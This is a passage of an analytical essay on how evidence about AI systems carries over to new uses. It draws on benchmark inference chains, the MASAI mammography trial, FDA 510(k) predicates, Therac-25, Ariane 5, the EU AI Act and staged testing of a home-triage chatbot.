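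Because of the circle, we can't be certain about the target without studying it, but deployment doesn't always require certainty. It requires enough evidence given the harm an error could do, and some of that evidence is often easy to get.

### From benchmark score to client loss

A decision to deploy usually depends on several of these steps in a row. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that the chain can fail even when each step is sound. The main example is a law firm that wants an AI program to draft research memos. A high benchmark score is supposed to mean fewer defects in the drafts. Lawyers then review the drafts, and fewer defects in the finished memos are supposed to mean fewer losses for clients.

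Two studies may be impossible to combine, even if both are about "legal tasks". Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of benchmark questions correctly, using texts supplied with each question. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in a program's drafts. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound, because neither study tested whether the program finds the right cases. The benchmark supplied the texts, and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts. If the program misses the most important case for 20 per cent of requests, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both figures are correct.

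A chain can also fail when the studies do match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the defects in its draft and Z the result after review. The correct way to combine the steps is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B),

summed over the possible values of D. A study of reviewers normally gives P(Z | D), how review turns out for a given defect, averaged over all systems. That can stand in for P(Z | D, B) if reviewers do equally well whichever system wrote the draft. They may not, because a better system may make mistakes that are harder to see.

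In a hypothetical example, two systems each write 100 drafts, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of all the defects.

| System | Defective drafts | Defects left, if reviewers catch 90% from each system | Defects left, if the better system's errors are harder to see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower benchmark score | 30 | 3 | 0 |

In the last column, reviewers catch all 30 of the weaker system's defects, which are invented citations, but only six of the stronger system's ten, which are missing cases. The overall catch rate is still 90 per cent (36 out of 40), but the stronger system now produces worse memos than the weaker one, despite its better score and better drafts.

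Averages can hide such differences in benchmark results too. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions for several models. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so a model's average score typically changed by less than one point.

Reynolds also describes avoiding the early links by measuring the finished memos. In a constructed example, an Ontario firm will accept defects in at most 3 per cent of memos. Of 200 reviewed memos on whether termination clauses are enforceable, it finds one defective. The firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2.35 per cent, so the program passes for that kind of request. Of 200 memos on how much notice an employee is owed, 18 are defective, so the program fails for that kind. Both kinds of request fall under employment law,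 so a combined figure would have hidden the difference.

This result would not show that the benchmark predicts defects, because the firm tested only one program, and a single score can't explain why some of its memos were good and others bad. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to compare several systems on the same requests, but it doesn't need to know that to decide about this program.

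The link from defects to client losses still has to be established, and counting defective memos can't establish it. A missing case may not affect the advice, or it may lose the client a lawsuit. If the stronger system's four remaining defects are all missing cases that change the advice, they could cost clients more money than a dozen bad citations that a court clerk spots and a lawyer corrects the same day.

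## What do other fields require when a proven system is put to a new use?

A law firm can check a few hundred of its own memos before it relies on a program. Nobody can test a medicine or a rocket that cheaply, so medicine and engineering have long had rules about how far success in one use counts towards another. Some rules require a new trial in the new use, while others let a maker show that its product is equivalent to one already on sale, or give credit for years of good service. American and European regulators already hear arguments based on all three from companies that sell AI.

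### Fresh trials

A company that wants to sell a medicine for a second disease normally has to run trials in patients who have that disease. It can reuse much of what it learned about doses and side effects, but it needs new evidence that the medicine works, because a drug that helps one group of patients can harm another. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs meant for dangerous heart rhythms to heart attack survivors with milder irregularities. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors expected this to save lives. When researchers ran a randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

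Those doctors broke no law, because in most countries doctors may prescribe a medicine off-label, for a use that the regulator has not approved. This exception exists because a company has little reason to pay for a trial of an old, cheap drug in children or in people with a rare disease, and those patients can't wait for an approval that nobody will apply for. Off-label use lets a doctor who knows the patient judge whether the new use is similar enough to the approved one, but it produces little evidence unless someone records the results.

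Researchers in Sweden ran a fresh trial, called MASAI, of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Half the women in the trial had this standard reading, and a commercial AI program scored the cancer risk of the other half's scans from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested the software together with its users, in an ordinary screening programme.

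*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women who enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the AI method only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher than that of the standard method.

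| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's rate was 12 per cent lower, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The method narrowly passed, but AusDoc's headline overstates the result because the difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

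Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers, or about 338 against 262 based on the published rates. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have helped, while others might never have harmed anyone. Data on deaths from breast cancer would help to settle how much the extra detections helped, but the final results don't include them.

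Kristina Lång, who led the trial, expects the method to have a general impact in countries that use mammography. The results support that best for programmes like Sweden's. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the AI method would save far less reading and would have to be compared with a single reader. A country with very few radiologists might want the software to clear low-risk scans on its own, but MASAI didn't test this, because at least one specialist looked at every scan. Repeating the trial everywhere would be slow. This one took nearly five years from the first participant to the final results, so a developer that released a new version every year would always be selling software several versions newer than the one tested.

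### Equivalence

Most AI medical devices reach the American market by a much quicker route, the 510(k) notification. The maker names a predicate, an earlier device legally on sale, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that "substantially equivalent" means at least as safe and effective. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and supply data to support equivalence.

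This is a legal form of the similarity premise at the start of the inference. The choice of predicate also determines how regulators classify the device and what information they need to judge it, as *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The agency cleared 159 through 510(k), typically in 151 days, while the other nine went through a route for new kinds of device, typically in 372 days. Of the 141 different predicates (the existing devices used for comparison) that makers named, 50 did not use AI. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries reported both how often the device caught the condition and how often it correctly ruled it out. The FDA may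 have seen data that it didn't publish, but a hospital choosing a device usually can't see that data.

A predicate without AI can be a fair comparison. If a program measures the same part of the heart that a technician used to measure by hand, its measurements can be checked against the technician's. Many AI devices also differ from their predicates only in small ways. But *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found larger differences in intensive care, where three products had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

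Small differences can also add up, since a new device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Suppose regulators let each new screening program have up to 20 per cent more interval cancers than the program before it, the same margin as in MASAI. After four steps the rate could be

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07

times the original, although every program passed its comparison. The 510(k) rules set no such margin, but any tolerance would allow some drift. In 2024 the typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, so a chain could easily gain four links in a decade. Comparing every new program with the original standard would prevent this, as MASAI did by using double reading.

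Some makers have advertised AI abilities that their FDA clearance did not cover. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared 119 clearance summaries with the makers' advertising and found that 12.6 per cent did not match.

### Therac-25

In the 1980s the FDA required only a notification of this kind for the Therac-25, a machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the Therac-25's software to two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and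 January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

In Tyler, Texas, the fault appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the software moved the equipment into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. AECL later measured a dose of 25,000 rads under these conditions, compared with about 200 in an ordinary treatment. Only a fast typist could trigger the fault, so it became more likely as operators gained practice.

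The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries triggered the fault, but independent interlocks had kept the beam off each time. The Therac-20's safe record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and AECL had kept only the software for the Therac-25. The interlocks were a support factor in Cartwright's sense, and the blown fuses were the only sign of how often they were needed.

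AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. Leveson and Turner reject the idea that heavy use makes software safe to reuse. They argue that safety belongs to the whole system and "is not a quality of the software itself".

### When past service counts

Engineers have rules for using a good record as evidence. The main international standard for electronic safety equipment, IEC 61508, allows them to call a component "proven in use". According to T6A's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), firms use this argument when they know a component well but nobody has assessed it under the standard. The firm using the component is responsible for making sure the whole safety system complies.

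The standard has four safety levels, each with a limit on dangerous failures. The formula for driverless cars, n ≈ 3/r, gives the length of record needed, with hours in place of miles.

| Safety level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 2 | one in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 3 | one in 10 million hours | 30 million |
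| 4 | one in 100 million hours | 300 million |

A hundred units could collect 300,000 hours in about four months but would need 342 years to collect 300 million. It therefore makes sense that IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) covers proven-in-use claims for software only at the two lowest levels.

Besides a long record, Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (2013) requires that the software receive the same inputs as before, in the same proportions, and that its owners have detected every failure. (The paper attaches 90 per cent confidence to the 300,000 hours, but the formula gives 95.) Schäbe and Braband's *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) derives similar conditions from the mathematics of rare events. It also points out that fixing a bug usually creates a different component, whose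 record starts again from zero.

The standard's wording is looser. Omron, which makes industrial equipment, quotes a requirement that earlier conditions be the same as, or "sufficiently close to", the new ones. The rules for transporting nuclear flasks contained almost the same phrase. Ladkin shows the danger with a hypothetical temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without failing. In its earlier plants, extreme heat was rare, and operators always shut down and restarted afterwards. A new customer's plant gets that hot every day and keeps running. The sensor also has new supporting chips, which send more error signals in the heat. Its error log overflows, and it fails about every two weeks. All these conditions were within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could easily have called the two uses similar.

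Most AI products would struggle to meet these conditions. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the program and the chip must stay exactly the same throughout a long record, which prevents developers from improving a system by retraining it. Waymo's mileage would not qualify under a strict reading because it combines many software versions. That reading may be too strict, since a developer can test whether a new version drives at least as well as the old one.

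### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time on 4 June 1996 and lasted about 40 seconds. Its guidance units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, which had flown successfully for years. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out what happened:

1. A routine that aligned the guidance sensors before lift-off kept running during the first 40 seconds of flight.
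2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became much larger than the engineers had expected.
3. The software tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
4. The software had no way to handle that error, so the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
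5. The main unit sent out a diagnostic code, which the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered sharply and began to break up, which set off its self-destruct system.

The routine had no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it had allowed a quick restart if someone stopped the countdown at the last moment, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

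An analysis had found seven variables that might cause such an error, and the programmers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they thought the values could not get too large. Nobody had checked this assumption against Ariane 5's flight path, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

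This omission also explains why the supplier's tests missed the fault. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, so it never simulated an Ariane 5 launch. Engineers did simulate whole flights many times, but with software stand-ins for the guidance units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. The Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in relying on separate tests of the unit or on its earlier use. It found that feeding simulated flight signals into a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault.

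Ariane 4 flew 116 missions through 2003. Schäbe and Braband assume that the guidance component worked without error in all of them, since the three failures had other causes. At about an hour per mission, that record would still be far too short for the lowest safety level, and it was even shorter in 1996. But a much longer record wouldn't have helped, because Ariane 4 could have flown for 300,000 hours without ever producing the number that Ariane 5 produced in its first minute.

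### Change of purpose under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act tries to deal with new uses through a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the setting and conditions. A system counts as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes choosing job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the system, use data that suit the context, examine their assumptions about what those data measure, and tell users about the system's limits.

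The Act also lets providers test some high-risk systems on real people before selling them, under a plan that the authorities approve and normally with the participants' consent. These tests are optional and can last six months, extendable once by up to six more. That is long enough to discover blurred photographs or confused users, but MASAI's researchers had to wait two years after screening to count the cancers it had missed. For most uses on the list, providers check their own compliance, so the Act is less strict than the rules for medicines.

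Under the EU AI Act, a company that buys an AI system and puts it to a new, high-risk use takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A firm that bought a chatbot to write letters and now wants it to rank job applicants will have to show that it is fit for ranking them. The Act also bans using some systems in certain new settings. For instance, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

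Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives their start dates, as amended that year.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list |
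| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only the one on quality management had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The delay lets the firm with the chatbot rank applicants for another year before these duties begin.

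General-purpose models fit this approach badly because their makers offer them for almost any use. The Act therefore has separate rules for the models, based on their capabilities, and applies intended purpose to the systems that people build with them. This works reasonably well when a company sells a hiring product, because the company has named the use and can test it, but less well when the firm that chose the use can't access the model's training data or control its updates. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do in its terms.

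A user can also change a model's purpose with a single prompt. A manager who pastes ten applications into a chatbot and asks for the best three has started using it for hiring, although nobody has bought or modified anything. The purpose can change even if the prompt stays the same. In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, a program predicts how long employees will stay, and an employer starts to read a low score as a sign that an applicant isn't diligent. The program may predict length of employment as accurately as before, but nobody has tested whether it can measure diligence.

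## What evidence should be required before a capability is assumed to carry over?

Nobody can test every use that a prompt makes possible, but a company or hospital that deliberately gives a system a new job can gather evidence in stages, starting with cheap checks that can't hurt anyone. A bad system will then usually fail before it reaches the people it could harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, sets out six stages for programs that help doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs, from tests on old records through a randomised trial to monitoring after release. A general standard needs two more steps at the start, because people have to say what they are claiming before they can test it.

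| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the claim: version, users, setting and tolerable harm | Claims too vague for any result to contradict | Whether the claim is true |
| 2. List the five differences between source and target | Uses that a known difference already makes unsuitable | Differences nobody has thought of |
| 3. Test on past cases from the target domain | Systems that fail even with good records | Cases that never entered the records |
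| 4. Run in shadow | Trouble with the current mix of cases, missing data or slow connections | What people do with the output |
| 5. Run a limited trial with real users and a comparison group | Systems that are clearly worse than what people do now | Rare harms, and other places |
| 6. Expand in stages, with conditions for stopping | Failure rates far above the limit | Very rare failures |
| 7. Repeat when the model or setting changes | Reliance on results that no longer apply | How much to repeat |

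### A chatbot for triage at home

The maker of a chatbot with top scores on medical exams might want people to use it at home to find out whether they need emergency care, an appointment or just rest. The claim that the chatbot is "safe for triage" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that a named version, used by adults in one region without a clinician's help, wrongly reassures fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who need emergency care.

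The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. Suppose 1 user in 50 needs emergency care, and the chatbot sends all of them to hospital along with a tenth of the other users. Out of every 1,000 users, it sends 20 who need to go and 98 who don't. Ramaswamy and colleagues found errors in 35 per cent of ChatGPT Health's responses to non-urgent cases.

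Then the company has to define a miss, which is hard. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the Mount Sinai cases on other models, a doctor reviewed 15 disputed answers and judged how urgent each case was. The doctor's judgment fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six of them. It is safer to define a miss by what later happened to the patient, when that can be determined.

The tolerable error rate depends on what people do now. A limit that is too lax for a city with a good nurse phone line may be too strict for a village where people now guess.

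| Difference | Medical exam | Triage at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A complete case in medical language | A worried person's own words, perhaps without the key symptom |
| Task | Choose an answer | Ask the right questions, then judge urgency |
| People | An examiner marks the answer | The user decides whether to follow it |
| Opponents | None | Few, unless people exaggerate to get an earlier appointment |
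| Cost of error | A lost mark | Possibly a death |

The exam score is good evidence of medical knowledge, but it says little about any of these rows.

### Past cases, and how many

Hospital records are the easiest evidence to obtain from close to the target domain. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used notes on 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department to compare urgency ratings from seven 2025 models with those of the doctors on duty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.467 and ChatGPT-5 Instant scored 0.176. ChatGPT-5 Instant also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors had admitted to hospital.

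Newer models may do much better, but a study like this would have the same limits if it tested them. The study did not follow the patients up, so some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes. It also left out answers in the wrong format, between 2 and 10 per cent depending on the model, and in real use each of those would be a failure. The bigger gap for home triage is that the records cover only people who came to hospital, and the most dangerous case is someone who should have come but stayed at home.

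The limit of 1 in 1,000 determines how many urgent cases the test needs. The formula for failure-free miles, which doctors call the rule of three, also applies here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. For 95 per cent confidence, the rule requires 3,000 urgent cases with none missed, which is 3 ÷ (1/1,000).

A chatbot can be much better than the limit and still fail that test through bad luck. If it really misses 1 urgent case in 10,000, it has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one of 3,000. A larger test that allows a miss or two is fairer, provided the company chooses the test size and the number of allowed misses beforehand.

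| Misses allowed | Urgent cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The cases also have to be independent. Mount Sinai's 64 responses to clear emergencies came from 16 versions of each of four written cases. Even 64 separate cases with no misses would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 5 per cent.

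A few large hospitals could supply 3,000 urgent records. But clinicians wrote those records, so a perfect result would only rule out the chatbot giving bad advice when it has good information. It would not test the patient's side of the conversation.

### Shadow running

Shadow running captures the real mix of patients and the way staff work, which old records may not, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. British researchers first ran an AI program for chest X-rays in shadow and used the results to choose its settings and prepare a safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that hospitals have no formal guidance on shadow running and that methods vary widely.

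A chatbot is hard to test in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its advice, because it needs a patient to answer its questions. It could follow calls to a nurse phone line and record what it would have advised, but the nurse would choose the questions, so the test wouldn't show whether the chatbot would have asked about chest pain.

### A trial with real users

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly safe way to test a medical chatbot with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot, up to five days before seeing a doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm, but no conversation had to be stopped. AMIE's list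 of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, although the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 3 per cent. The study also can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, because clinic staff had ruled emergencies out before inviting anyone. Patients needed a computer or similar device rather than a mobile phone, and the study had no comparison group.

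A trial of home triage could offer the chatbot to a random half of the households in a region and record how many people with urgent problems got care in time. The other half would do whatever they do now, which may include asking a different chatbot. Randomising households rather than individuals makes sense because relatives share advice.

If 80 per cent of urgent cases currently reach care in time, researchers would need about 200 urgent cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 90 per cent. To find that many urgent cases, they would need about 20,000 users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would require about 70 per cent more people.

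The same guidelines recommend fixing the model version and stating the conclusion in a set form. For triage, the conclusion might read, "Among adults in this region, access to this version raised timely care by X points over three months, compared with usual habits. Any wider claim needs more evidence." A company that can't complete this statement is probably claiming too much. The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that following them improves trials.

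Only a test with real users can show whether they follow good advice. In Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent of them as safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20 per cent of the warnings and partly followed another 57 per cent, and the experts thought that most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Testing only the quality of the warnings would have made the tool look far more useful than it was.

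### Expanding, and knowing when to stop

A trial of 20,000 people would give the chatbot about 200 urgent cases, far short of 3,000. The company would have to collect the rest while it expanded, so it needs a rule for stopping. For example, it could pause if the chatbot missed two of the first 500 urgent cases. A chatbot with a miss rate exactly at the limit would trigger that pause about 9 per cent of the time, and one with ten times that miss rate would trigger it about 96 per cent of the time.

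The rule works only if somebody finds out about the misses. Someone the chatbot wrongly reassured may end up in hospital and never tell the company. So the company would need access to users' hospital records, with their consent.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, describes how unprepared the field is to monitor AI systems after release. It draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, that trusted standards were missing, and that nobody had planned what to do when something looked wrong. Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the European Union nevertheless requires monitoring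 after release for high-risk systems.

Incident counts from monitoring are easy to misread because they depend on how much people use a system as well as how it behaves, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows with driverless cars. Reported misses may double only because the number of users has doubled, so the chatbot's maker has to count all urgent cases as well as the misses. It has to set this up before launch, because data that nobody recorded usually can't be recovered.

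### When the model changes

All of this evidence concerns one version of the model. When the company replaces it, it can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 stored cases and ask doctors to read those where the versions' answers differ. If they differ on 2 per cent, doctors would have 60 cases to read, which would take a few days. This would show whether the new version handles written notes worse. It wouldn't reveal a change in how the chatbot questions people, so the company would also have to repeat part of the trial. Evidence about the setting lasts longer, because replacing the model doesn't change, for example, whether people in the region can get a same-day appointment.

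A trial can collect evidence within months, although some people doubt that evidence can keep up with the technology. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Publishing is often the slowest part of a trial. The Kenyan researchers enrolled and followed up their patients in only 14 weeks, but the journal accepted their paper more than ten months after enrolment ended. Tests on written cases can be quicker than trials. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) dates the first independent test of ChatGPT Health to 23 February, less than seven weeks after the product's launch.

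A company can act on its own results long before a journal publishes them, and it can keep the tested version in service until the new one has passed. The drawback is that some patients would get an older and probably weaker model for a few months. The arrangement also works only if the supplier agrees to keep the old version running.

### Safety cases

Somebody has to judge whether all the evidence together is enough, and many industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them.

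Suppose the claim is that adults can safely use the chatbot at home, and part of the evidence might be that it had no misses on 3,000 old records. The argument has to explain why a result from clinicians' notes applies to patients' own words. People usually leave out this similarity premise, and a good safety case makes the omission easy to notice. Feakins and colleagues found such an omission in one published framework for AI, which gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but no argument connecting the two.

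They also object that AI developers mostly write safety cases at the end, to show that their tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. This is hard for AI developers, who often can't tell which choices make a model reliable and have to depend more on tests. But they can still build safeguards into the service around the model. The triage company could display an emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain or trouble breathing, whatever the chatbot replies. This would serve the same purpose as the interlocks that AECL removed from its radiotherapy machine.

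A safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. Some AI researchers suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also note that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, so their rejection is a weak reason not to read both.

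### Deploying to learn

OpenAI, by contrast, defends "iterative deployment" in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company releases a system, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had added safeguards.

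The company is right that some problems appear only in use, as the nurses in Thailand and the snow in Ukraine show. But OpenAI's internal release was close to a limited trial, with few users, people watching and a decision to stop, so it doesn't show that a public release is a good way to learn. A company also learns little about missed emergencies from public users unless it finds out what happened to them afterwards.

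Researchers at the University of Oxford argue that chatbots, like new medicines, should be tested in the real world before release. Their randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), had 1,298 people work through invented medical scenarios. The researchers and OpenAI both want evidence from real users, so they disagree mostly about how many people should have access to the system before that evidence is available.

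### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also do harm, as RAND researchers have argued about driverless cars. The surer we are that the chatbot helps, the more this argument applies to it.

Suppose people will use the chatbot for T months, a trial would delay it by d months, and it would either help or harm the same number of people each month. Let p be the probability that it helps. Releasing it at once has an expected benefit of

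pT − (1 − p)T,

counted in months of benefit. Running the trial first, and releasing the chatbot only if it helps, gives p(T − d). Releasing at once is better only if

p > T / (T + d).

If T is 24 and the trial takes three months, the company should skip the trial only if it is more than 89 per cent sure that the chatbot helps. A longer trial strengthens the case for early release by lowering this threshold, which falls to 67 per cent if the trial takes a year.

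The calculation assumes that the trial always gives the right answer and that, without it, nobody would notice for two years that the chatbot was harmful. The case for releasing earlier is stronger with good monitoring and weaker if the harms would be larger than the benefits. Still, 89 per cent is a high level of confidence to base on exam scores, given that better clinical notes in Kenya and Nigeria did not clearly lead to better care.

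### Who has to prove what

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's account of iterative deployment biases it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, critics would have to prove harm, usually without the data they need. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best access to the evidence is often the least independent judge of it.

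The company should therefore have to show that its result carries over, because it chose the new use, profits from it and holds the records. Outsiders should be able to check its evidence. But the burden needs a limit. Once the company has tested the differences on its list, a critic who wants to stop the release should have to name another and give some reason to think it matters.

How much evidence the company must provide should also depend on the potential harm and who would bear it. A driverless car needs stronger evidence than a film recommender, partly because pedestrians never chose to take part.

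### Does broad ability lower the requirement?

Makers of general models can argue that a system that succeeds at thousands of different tasks needs less testing on the next one. This is partly right. Unlike MYCIN, a modern chatbot would recommend fluids for a cholera patient, so a company could reasonably skip many tests of its medical knowledge.

The evidence would still need to include a test for rare misses. Even if an exam matched home triage perfectly, a score of 99 per cent would allow ten errors in every 1,000 cases, when the limit is one. Broad ability may also help the chatbot ask about a symptom, but it can't make the patient mention it.

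The company also can't count on a capable model to flag its own mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots rated the urgency of written cases and their own confidence in each answer. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6 per cent were high. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, always with high confidence, so a service that passed only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have caught none of them.
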